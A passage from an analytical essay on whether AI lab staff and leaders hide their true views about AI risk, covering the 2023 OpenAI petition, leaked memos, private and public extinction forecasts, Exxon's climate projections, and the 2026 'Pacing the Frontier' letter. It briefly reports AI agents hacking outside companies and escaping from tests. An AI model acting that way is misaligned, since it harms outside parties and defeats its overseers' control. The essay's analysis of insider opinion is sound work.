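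Refusing to sign became more conspicuous as the number of signatures grew. A holdout was one of about 270 people when 500 had signed, but one of about 40 by the time 95 percent had. If Altman returned, he and the holdouts' colleagues could easily work out who those 40 were. The first few hundred signatures are therefore probably better evidence of sincere support than the last few hundred. But people who signed early may have felt pressure too. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that longtime employees had called colleagues late on Sunday night and urged them to sign.

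Very different levels of private support for Altman's return could have led about 95 percent of staff to sign. If 96 percent of staff wanted him back, 99 percent of them signed, and nobody else did, the total would be about 95 percent. It would also be about 95 percent if only 60 percent wanted him back, 99 percent of them signed, and 90 percent of the others signed to avoid standing out.

In the second version, 60 percent of all staff want Altman back, compared with 62 percent of those who signed. A missing signature is much more informative, because about 87 percent of those who didn't sign do not want him back, compared with 40 percent of all staff. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a nearly unanimous petition reveals so little about any particular signatory.

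OpenAI employees who expected to become rich from a sale of employee shares had a strong reason to want the old leadership back. Fortune reported that the sale had been under way at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. According to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, some buyers had recently been offered blocks of shares at valuations above $100 billion, but that market dried up when the board fired Altman. Some investors were considering writing down their holdings to zero.

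Wanting to protect the value of her shares would not make her signature insincere. She would have voted for Altman's return in a secret ballot too, since her shares would be worth just as much if nobody knew how she voted. She would be misrepresenting her motives only if she told people that she was acting purely for the company's mission. Critics who point to the money are questioning why staff wanted Altman back, rather than whether they did.

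The threat to join Microsoft is more likely to have been insincere. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarises Business Insider's reporting that current and former staff disliked the idea of working there. They thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic, and they stood to lose money by moving. If so, some signatories sincerely wanted the letter's demands met but were bluffing the board about their willingness to leave. Altman returned before the threat was tested, so it isn't known how many would have left.

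Employees who doubted Altman could have signed the letter sincerely, because it didn't ask for an opinion of his honesty. It criticized the way the board had removed him and said the directors had shown they lacked the competence to oversee the company. The petition therefore shows that almost everyone at OpenAI was willing to be seen opposing the board, but not how many of them trusted Altman, even though they were asking for his return. One signer had written 52 pages against him, which is a good reason to be careful about treating a signature as a sign of trust.

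### Do messages to staff reveal a leader's real opinion?

In July 2025, WIRED obtained a Slack message that Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff. He told them that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would enrich "dictators", which he called a real downside and said he was "not thrilled about". He also wrote that the idea that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

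Amodei had argued in public that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, noted that the company had opposed funding from authoritarian regimes. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasts the message with Anthropic's refusal of Saudi money in 2024 and accuses its leaders of "singing a dramatically different tune".

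The two positions are easier to reconcile than that suggests. A government that buys a small stake with no control over the company does not set the terms for its technology, and a chief executive who once turned down such money may later decide that he has to accept it. Amodei also told his employees plainly that he was compromising. The contrast is mostly between his earlier and later positions, so it is weak evidence that he told the public one thing and his staff another at the same time.

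The chief executive's Slack message could itself be a public view in Kuran's sense, adapted to a smaller and more sympathetic audience than the general public. Many people join Anthropic because they care about how AI affects the world, and they would rather hear that he had qualms about the deal than that he was delighted with it. He may have felt those qualms, but he would have had reason to express them in any case. As the leader of a large AI company, he would also have known that a message to all staff may end up in the press.

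Another leaked memo shows that people don't always stand by what they write internally. In March 2026 Amodei apologised for a memo in which he had called OpenAI employees "gullible", and walked it back, according to *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026). At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of War, which had designated it a supply chain risk. He may have written the memo in anger and later thought better of it, or he may have meant all of it and apologised because he had to. Outsiders can read both statements but can't tell which was closer to his considered opinion.

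### Who decides what becomes public?

That same week, ordinary staff criticised their employer openly, with no need for a leak. *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action* (Palazzolo, 2026) reported that current and former OpenAI employees had posted concerns on social media about the company's own agreement with the Pentagon. Private messages usually become news because they clash with what their senders say in public, so the published ones make such clashes look more common than they are.

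In a hypothetical example, a lab's leaders write 1,000 internal messages about strategy in a year, and 990 match what they say in public. An unhappy employee gives the other 10 to a reporter, who publishes the three most striking. The report is accurate, but every message readers see contradicts a public statement, even though only 1 percent of all the messages do.

A lawsuit reduces this problem because a company has to hand over documents it would not have chosen to release, but the lawyers still decide which lines to quote. In a court filing, Musk's side said he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In the fuller call notes that OpenAI published, he was discussing how to turn the nonprofit into something essentially philanthropic "and is B-corp or C-corp or something" (a C-corp is an ordinary American corporation). He also said that the nonprofit should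 still exist in some form. The longer extract changes the meaning considerably, but OpenAI, also a party to the case, chose which extracts to publish.

Selection can also hide disagreement. People with the most to lose may never put their doubts in writing, or may use disappearing messages, as the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 reportedly did. A lack of leaked doubts from a team is therefore poor evidence that its members have none. OpenAI also asked those three to unlock their personal phones, which gave its remaining staff more reason to share doubts only in conversation, where reporters and courts are unlikely to find them.

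## Do insiders' private forecasts differ from public ones?

If a lab employee tells an interviewer that she is "concerned" about AI and tells a friend that she is "very worried", nobody can say whether she has expressed two different views. Numerical forecasts are easier to compare. Suppose she says on a conference panel that AI has a 10 percent chance of doing most of her job by the end of 2027, and writes 40 percent in an internal planning document the same week. The gap is 30 points. If outsiders collected 20 such pairs of forecasts and eight of the predicted events happened, they would know that her private figures had been the accurate ones.

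No one seems to have published both a private and a public forecast of the same event by the same person at a frontier lab. The available forecasts come from different people and cover different events and periods. They still help in judging two common suspicions: that staff privately expect much worse than they admit, and that leaders exaggerate the danger to sell their products.

Most of these forecasts are rough. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but also quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". That is a good reason not to rely on his figure. But even a guess can reveal falsification, because someone who gives each audience a different number is tailoring it to them.

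### What have insiders estimated?

In March 2024, Gladstone AI, a company, published a report on AI and national security commissioned by the US State Department. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024). It also privately asked experts at frontier labs how likely it was that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent, according to the Business Standard's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans*, which notes that the report called these estimates informal.

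The table sets those answers beside estimates that insiders have given under their own names.

| Who | Setting | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts at frontier labs | Private, anonymous in print | AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" | 2024 | 4–20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Named, interview | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Named, social media | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
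| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Named, video | Human extinction | Not stated | At least 10% |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Named | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | 65% |

The private estimates seem far more alarming. A constant risk of 4 percent a year would add up to about 34 percent over a decade, and 20 percent a year would add up to 89 percent. Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade is only about 1 percent a year.

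But the events are very different. A cyberattack that did lasting damage in many countries might count as global and irreversible even if it killed nobody. The question was also about what an incident *could* lead to, so some experts may have estimated the chance of a dangerous near miss. And Gladstone probably heard from the more worried staff. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told Perrigo that the project had become a clearing house for researchers who weren't convinced that their organisations were on course to avoid catastrophe. He said many of them feared they would lose influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly.

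Since 2024 ended without such a catastrophe, the estimates can be scored, but the result is not very informative. A forecaster who said 4 percent gave the actual outcome a 96 percent chance, and one who said 20 percent gave it 80 percent. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour the first by only about 55 to 45. Some other remarks in the report cannot be scored at all. According to KRDO, one lab employee said that making a particular next-generation model openly available would be "horribly bad", because its powers of persuasion could "break democracy". Nobody can tell whether the employee was right without knowing which model was meant and what would count as breaking democracy.

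Hubinger and Nanda gave their figures in September 2026, Hubinger while supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Nanda gave his in a series of videos collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Both men gave minimums. Someone who privately puts the risk at 50 percent can truthfully say "over 10 percent", so these statements rule out a much lower private view but not a much higher one. There is no evidence that either man was holding back a higher number. A journalist could ask them for a best estimate and a range.

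Ten percent may also be a comfortable estimate for a lab's safety researcher to give in public. She would have to justify working at the lab if she said 70 percent, and the size of her team if she said 0.1 percent. If many researchers felt both pressures, their public estimates would cluster between those extremes even if their private ones varied widely. Outsiders can't test this without anonymous answers to the same question.

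### Are timelines easier to compare?

Forecasts of when AI will reach a certain level are easier to score than forecasts of extinction, because people will be alive to check them. In November 2026, Digg reported that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. He uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can.

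Earlier in the year, Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis had said that he expected AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. That means 2028 or 2029, which is later than Legg's date. But the two men are predicting different things, so the gap need not mean that one of them is giving the official line. Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. Both forecasts would be correct if a system met Legg's standard in 2027 and Hassabis's two years later.

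There is little evidence of insiders' private forecasts to compare with these dates. One lab employee complained to Gladstone that their lab lacked adequate measures to contain an AGI, even though the lab believed one was possible in the near term. This private account of the lab's beliefs matched what lab leaders say in public.

Public timelines from the labs have also held up fairly well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts underestimated that progress, and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it most. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If they had heavily exaggerated the pace of progress to impress investors, their forecasts should have been much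 less accurate. However, leaders have some power to make their forecasts come true by spending more on computing and hiring more researchers.

### How do the estimates compare with the companies' official wording?

At Anthropic, both the estimates from named staff and the company's own language describe a serious risk from advanced AI. Reuters, in the report carried by The Jerusalem Post, says Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that, the year before, Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. His figure is higher than Hubinger's minimum, but it covers many outcomes short of extinction.

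Hubinger's number gives an investor much more information than the prospectus wording, because "could pose" is true whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in two. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

OpenAI's public tone has changed more. In February 2015, before the company existed, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. His September 2024 essay about the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction and specified only one downside, disruption to jobs. Gladstone had published lab staff's private worries six months earlier, so in 2024 what some insiders were saying anonymously contrasted with how the best-known lab leader presented the future. But Gladstone did not identify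 which labs its sources worked for, so they may not have been Altman's own staff.

By September 2026, the contrast had shrunk. Altman had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and had just joined its board, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone built it without more robust alignment. Axios also quotes his view that "most people could die" in that case. This forecast is conditional and doesn't include a probability that anyone will build superintelligence that way, so readers can't compare it with Nanda's 10 percent.

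Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told CBS in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it. Nanda gave a numerical estimate of how likely that is.

Some apparent contradictions come from mixing up present and future systems. A company may say the model it is releasing is safe while one of its researchers puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10 percent. Both can be sincere, because the researcher is mostly thinking about models that don't exist yet.

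### Do most staff worry less than their leaders say?

Leo Gao, the OpenAI employee who wished that labs could coordinate to stop racing, has suggested that the larger gap runs the other way. On LessWrong, he guessed how many people at the labs take extinction risk seriously. One reader took his guess to mean that most staff don't believe their own leaders' warnings, and called this insane. The reader asked how people who work together every day and see the same evidence could reach such different conclusions and then show no interest in settling the matter, and wondered whether the labs had a taboo against discussing it.

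Gao thought no taboo was needed. He argued that for most people a job is just a job, and that they care about their pay, their families and whether their colleagues are pleasant. He doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones, or the average Waymo employee about self-driving cars. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, so recruits from Google or Amazon could bring their old culture with them and socialize with one another.

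Another participant replied that AI is different because extinction would affect the employees too. A third answered that something can matter hugely to a person's life without her forming an opinion about it, let alone acting on one. That seems right. Most people, for example, pay little attention to their own retirement.

Someone also objected that OpenAI's indifference was hardly natural for a company founded out of concern about AI. Gao had said that many worried people refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. The objector thought the obvious interpretation was that the company had filtered out people with strong views on safety. Gao gave a milder explanation, that most had left because they felt sidelined or unhappy.

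Gao's guess is one person's impression of a fast-growing workforce, and another reader reasonably asked what he was basing it on. But Gao is worried himself, so he had no obvious motive to make his colleagues sound relaxed. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* don't contradict him, since they are a minority of a company that employs thousands. His guess also fits surveys of the wider field, in which few industry researchers named extinction as their greatest worry.

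He could be right without most staff falsifying their views. An engineer who has never thought about extinction has no forecast to hide. An engineer who privately considers the danger absurd is falsifying her views if she tells colleagues or recruits that she joined to help humanity survive it.

The OpenAI employee who publicly called the odds tiny reasoned that existentially dangerous superintelligence would take longer to arrive than other kinds, which would take longer than AGI. He also argued that killing everyone on Earth is very hard, that few people would want to do it, and that many would work to prevent it as the danger became apparent. He stressed that his estimate accounted for humanity's response.

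Colleagues who agree about the risk can sound far apart if only one of them accounts for future efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose two engineers both think there is a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody does anything more to prevent it, and an 80 percent chance that efforts to prevent it will work. Asked about the risk, one says 30 percent to describe the danger that people must deal with. The other multiplies 30 percent by the 20 percent chance that prevention fails, and says 6 percent. One engineer could also give both answers, 30 percent when arguing for a bigger safety budget and 6 percent when reassuring her parents. She would be choosing which figure to stress, and would mislead her listeners only if they didn't know which question she was answering.

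### Why an average can hide the disagreement

In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, 200 put the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent and the other 800 put it at 1 percent. The average is 8.8 percent, an estimate no employee holds. A reporter with contacts on the safety team hears 40 percent, while a customer who deals with the sales staff hears 1 percent. If the two compared what they heard, they might conclude that the company tells reporters one thing and customers another, even though every employee was sincere.

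If four-fifths of a lab's staff thought a forecast of 10 percent was far too high and the rest thought it was far too low, the chief executive could still say "about 10 percent" in public and be close to the staff average.

The median, or middle answer, would be 1 percent. It describes the typical employee better, but it would stay at 1 percent even if the frightened minority grew to 499 people. A lab that published only its median could therefore miss a large change in opinion among the people who study the risks most closely.

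Misstatements in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, as they can in a survey total. Suppose all 1,000 employees say 10 percent when colleagues can hear them, because that is the chief executive's figure, but split as before in an anonymous poll. The average falls only from 10 to 8.8 percent, even though every employee misstated their view in public. Comparing the full spread of public and anonymous answers would reveal the misstatements.

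### Is public alarm a form of marketing?

In September 2026, many people suspected that labs talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and according to Axios, many people saw it as either a terrible communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The staff in the Palisade videos insisted that their concern was sincere, but they would say so whether or not it was. They also said that labs celebrate the people who build new models more than the people who urge caution, which would be odd if caution were the labs' main selling point.

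In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely examined the suspicion that fear of extinction serves the AI industry by collecting what technology executives had said about the risk. He reasoned that if the suspicion were right, the industry's richest companies should have been spreading the fear, but he found that most of their leaders dismissed it or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, compared how AI works to how a microwave oven works. Elon Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who explicitly warned of extinction.

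Lovely also argued that leaders who had once spoken bluntly about the risk grew more cheerful as their companies grew, with Altman as his clearest example. If alarm attracted money, he reasoned, they should have sounded more alarmed as they raised more. He thought investors, lawyers and the prospect of regulation were pushing them to play the risk down. An employee at one of the leading AI companies told him of discussing the risk at length with nearly everyone relevant "in very private settings", and said the concern was usually genuine.

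That private testimony is the most direct evidence, but it comes from one unnamed insider who had a reason to defend colleagues. The pattern among the giants is less decisive than it looks, because fear of AI could hurt them and still help a young lab. Microsoft and Amazon sell AI to cautious businesses, while the lab has to persuade investors and recruits that it is working on the most important technology in history. One reader replied that Altman's record fitted a cynical explanation equally well: he might have talked up the risk of extinction when OpenAI needed support as a safety project, and stopped when safety became expensive. Lovely largely accepted that this could have happened in at least one case, but guessed that Altman had meant what he wrote in 2015.

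The argument from growing cheerfulness has weakened, because by 2026 the leaders of much larger companies were warning of danger again. They could have been responding to AI agents breaking into outside systems, or to a new commercial need. A warning can also be both sincere and commercially useful. If Hubinger believes his 10 percent estimate, he isn't lying, even though it makes Anthropic's models sound formidable. The marketing theory implies falsification only if the people giving these warnings would give much lower numbers in private, and nobody has produced evidence that they would.

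### What did Exxon's internal forecasts show?

The best-documented case of a company's internal forecasts differing from its public line comes from the oil industry. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) analysed 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers that the company's scientists wrote or co-wrote. Twelve of these sources contained a total of 16 usable projections of global temperature. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections and took the other four from other researchers.

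The study compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 in most cases. It counted a projection as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain the difference between the predicted and observed trends. Ten of the 16 projections were accurate, or 63 percent. When each graph or table was counted once, 10 of 12 were accurate, or 83 percent. On average, the scientists had predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. Academic and government models from the same era averaged 0.19°C.

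In public, Exxon stressed how little anyone knew about climate change. A 1988 internal memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven" models or sheer speculation. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that no one really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models weren't good enough. An Exxon projection from 1982 had put the difference at 1.3°C. In 2004 the company still said that uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role in warming, although its internal reports had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

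This is strong evidence about the company, but it doesn't reveal what Raymond or Tillerson privately believed, since executives may distrust their own scientists. Many of the contrasting statements came from different people, more than a decade after the internal memos. Five of the 12 sources were scientific publications, so the forecasts weren't all secret. The case is therefore closer to an organisation practising what Kuran calls knowledge falsification than to an employee hiding her opinion from colleagues. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against the industry, which is a reason to read their interpretation with care, though other researchers can check the temperature comparisons.

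Supran and colleagues could test ExxonMobil's forecasts because they were dated, numerical and explicit about their assumptions, such as future carbon dioxide levels, and because independent scientists had since measured the temperature. Journalists uncovered key documents in 2015, and the researchers drew on public archives from InsideClimate News, the Climate Investigations Center and ExxonMobil.

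For a similar study of a frontier lab, researchers would need:

- dated internal forecasts of what its models would be able to do, with definitions and the computing power that the forecasters assumed;
- the risk estimates that staff gave executives or the board before the lab trained or released a model;
- anonymous staff forecasts, with the full spread of answers;
- internal guidance on how to describe those risks and dates to the public.

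Anyone comparing a lab's private forecasts with its public ones would have to look for gaps in both directions. Exxon's public statements were more reassuring than its internal forecasts, but a lab that exaggerated the danger would have lower internal estimates of risk than its leaders gave in speeches. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked against outcomes as forecasts of warming can, so the most useful records would be forecasts of earlier events, such as when AI would take over most of a lab's research or how often agents would escape from tests.

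Labs have legitimate reasons to keep internal forecasts secret for a while, because a forecast of a model's abilities can reveal how a company plans to build it. But outsiders waited 38 years to see Exxon's 1977 warnings, and a delay that long would make labs' forecasts useless for decisions about AI. A lab could give sealed copies to an independent body and agree to their release after a year or two, when some of the forecasts could be checked and most of the technical secrets would have lost their value.

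## Did the open letters and resignations reveal hidden views or new ones?

*Pacing the Frontier* opened on July 28, 2026 with 1,134 signatures from employees of AI companies. Two years earlier, the letter *A Right to Warn* had 13. The people who signed in 2026 may have held the same opinions all along but only then felt able to state them. Or they may have changed their minds as AI advanced, or waited until their bosses had said the same.

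### How thresholds produce sudden change

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled crowds in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose all ten members of a team privately think their lab is moving too fast, and their thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks up first. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to speak, two speakers are enough for the next, and so on until all ten have spoken.

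If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but no one joins her because everyone else is waiting for at least two others to speak. An outsider would then count one critic instead of ten, even though the team's private views are the same and the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

Kuran's 1989 article, *Sparks and Prairie Fires*, explains where thresholds come from. To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose an engineer would lose 10 units of standing by criticising her lab alone, and one unit less for each colleague who has already spoken. If she stays silent, she loses 4.5 units of self-respect. When five colleagues have spoken, she would still lose 5 units of standing by joining them, so she waits. When a sixth speaks, she would lose only 4, so she joins in, which makes her threshold six.

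That sixth colleague reveals a view she already held. But she might also speak because an incident has frightened her. If silence now does her 6.5 units of harm, her threshold drops to 4. Her threshold could also drop without any change in her opinion of the lab. If her chief executive endorsed the criticism, so that voicing it alone would do her only 7 units of harm, her threshold would drop to 3.

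These causes can work together. In the team where only one person spoke, suppose a security breach alarms one of the two people with a threshold of 2, and her threshold falls to 1. All ten now speak. The breach changed one person's mind, and the other eight who joined in already held their views but had kept quiet. A reporter who saw nine more people speak up after the breach could easily conclude that it had changed nine minds.

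In *Now out of Never*, Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People could not see one another's thresholds. In a poll taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76 percent of East Germans said the peaceful revolution had totally surprised them. Kuran also gave weight to signs that Moscow would not send troops to rescue the local governments, so even his best-known cascade involved some permission from those in power. He warned that after a revolution, people who were content with the old order have a reason to say they always opposed it. Lab employees who announced in 2026 that they had been worried for years may have been telling the truth, but saying so had also become easier.

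### From 13 signatures to more than a thousand

*A Right to Warn* appeared in June 2024, amid the fallout over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covered in *OpenAI #8*. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who go public after other routes fail. Six of the 13 withheld their names. Only five still worked at a lab, four of them anonymous OpenAI employees and the fifth Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Six of the seven who gave their names no longer worked at a lab, as the threshold model would predict.

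Over the next two years, individuals continued to speak publicly as they resigned. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with public farewells, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that he didn't specify why he was leaving, so his letter doesn't show which of Anthropic's actions he objected to.

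Current staff were also signing letters in large numbers before July. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use. *Pacing the Frontier* opened with 521 signatures from the same two companies. Lab staff therefore already knew before the July letter that they could sign things together.

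Warnings from leaders and staff alternated with alarming events throughout the summer.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Company leaders | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | | Anthropic calls for a coordinated way to pause | |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked outside companies | | |
| July 28 | | Anthropic and OpenAI endorse *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,134 employees have signed it |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | | |
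| September 6 | | OpenAI's chief scientist warns about the pace | |
| September 8–9 | | | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and colleagues support his warning |
| September 12–13 | | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown, and rival leaders agree | |
| October 3 | | | David Robinson explains why he left OpenAI |

### What did the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* ask for?

The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", covering both technology and governance. They did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

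The signers' comments on the letter's website are more varied than that. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. David Clyde, who works on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down.

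In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz credited the letter's drafters for writing "pace" instead of "pause" and for not spelling out the threat of extinction. He thought many signatories would not have signed if it had said "stop". Nate Soares, whose organisation wants a halt, called the letter decent but "softpedaling", and was sure that the companies' communications teams had fought hard over the phrasing.

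A softer letter is easier to sign, so it attracts more people and reveals less about each of them. A signature on *Pacing the Frontier* shows that someone was willing to support preparations for a slowdown. It doesn't show whether a researcher who signed wants her lab to stop tomorrow or only wants an emergency plan in reserve. If she wants it to stop, she may still be keeping most of her view to herself.

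### Who signed?

The table uses the list of signatories saved on launch day. The workforce shares are Andrew Trask's, as quoted by Mowshowitz. Trask counted signatures that evening, when there were slightly more than the saved list has, and divided by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatures at launch | Anonymous | Anonymous share | Rough share of workforce that signed |
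|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | Not calculated |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% | Not calculated |
| **Total** | **1,134** | **267** | **24%** | |

LinkedIn headcounts are approximate because people forget to update their profiles. Trask also divided the number of Google signatories by the number of Google DeepMind staff, but some of those signatories work elsewhere in Google, including a security officer at Google Cloud. The share of DeepMind staff who signed is therefore probably lower than 1.9 percent.

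Most staff could ignore the July 2026 letter without standing out, because non-signers were a large majority at every lab. Even at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, about nine in ten employees did not. By contrast, about 95 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 petition to bring back Sam Altman, so the few holdouts were easy to notice. Pressure to sign the 2026 letter may have been much greater on a small research team whose manager had signed. Many other employees may not have heard of the letter before it came out.

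### Had staff been hiding their views?

If long-hidden opinions had come out in a cascade, the people with the least to lose should have signed first and more cautious colleagues later. Signatures should have come faster as names accumulated. Anonymity should have been common among the early signatories and rarer once enough people had signed to make signing less risky.

Growth in the public count slowed. The count reached 1,293 by the morning of July 30, according to Notebookcheck, 1,324 by August 2, when Willison wrote about the letter, and 1,386 by September. So 159 people joined in the first two days, 31 in the next three, and 62 in the weeks after that. Most staff of the leading labs could now see more than a thousand colleagues and competitors on the list, but very few added their names.

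A cascade could still have happened before the launch. The Decoder reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. They must have gathered the first 1,134 signatures before the public saw any, and someone may have agreed to sign only after hearing that 50 colleagues had. The published list doesn't show whether this happened, because it puts chief scientists and executives at the top regardless of when they signed.

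The decline in anonymity fits a cascade better. Four of the five current employees who signed *A Right to Warn* withheld their names, compared with about a quarter of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But five people are a tiny group, and they were making demands of their own employers, while the later signatories asked the government for something that two of the largest employers had endorsed.

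Each of the 267 anonymous signatories held a view they would state only if the public couldn't identify them. It is less clear whose reaction they feared, because current and future employers, government officials and strangers can all see a name on a website. One OpenAI employee who signed by name expected complaints from his "accelerationist followers", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

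Some of the best-known signatories of the 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had already made their opinions public. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote when he left OpenAI in May 2024 that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler had already signed *A Right to Warn*.

Jacob Coxon made the most direct accusation of preference falsification by insiders. A researcher who had worked on pretraining, he resigned on September 8 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his announcement, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he heard the same people "express fear privately".

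Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), so he had less reason than most to exaggerate for money. Three researchers who stayed at Anthropic backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger said he was correct, Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate", and Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Their support is good evidence that serious fear was common in their circles, but weaker evidence that particular executives were misrepresenting their views, because neither Coxon nor his supporters compared anyone's private statements with their public ones.

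Coxon later told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making fallback plans and that some were considering buying rural property in case of imminent instability (The News International, *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says*, 2026). Someone who spends her savings on a refuge probably believes what she says about the danger, but considering a purchase costs nothing, and the account is second-hand.

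Marks added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This fits Leo Gao's guess that most lab staff don't think much about extinction. If both men are right, executives would be hiding the most fear, despite having plenty of power to act on it, and surveys of ordinary engineers would find little fear.

Coxon's record shows how hard it is to date a change of view. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* under his own name in July, and six weeks later he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He may have thought so in July and signed the milder statement because it was the one available. His opinion may have hardened in August, or deciding to leave may have freed him to say what he had held back. David Robinson was also a launch signatory, listed as a member of OpenAI's safety systems team. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style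 safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had led transparency work there and that, after quitting, he argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

### Did events change their minds?

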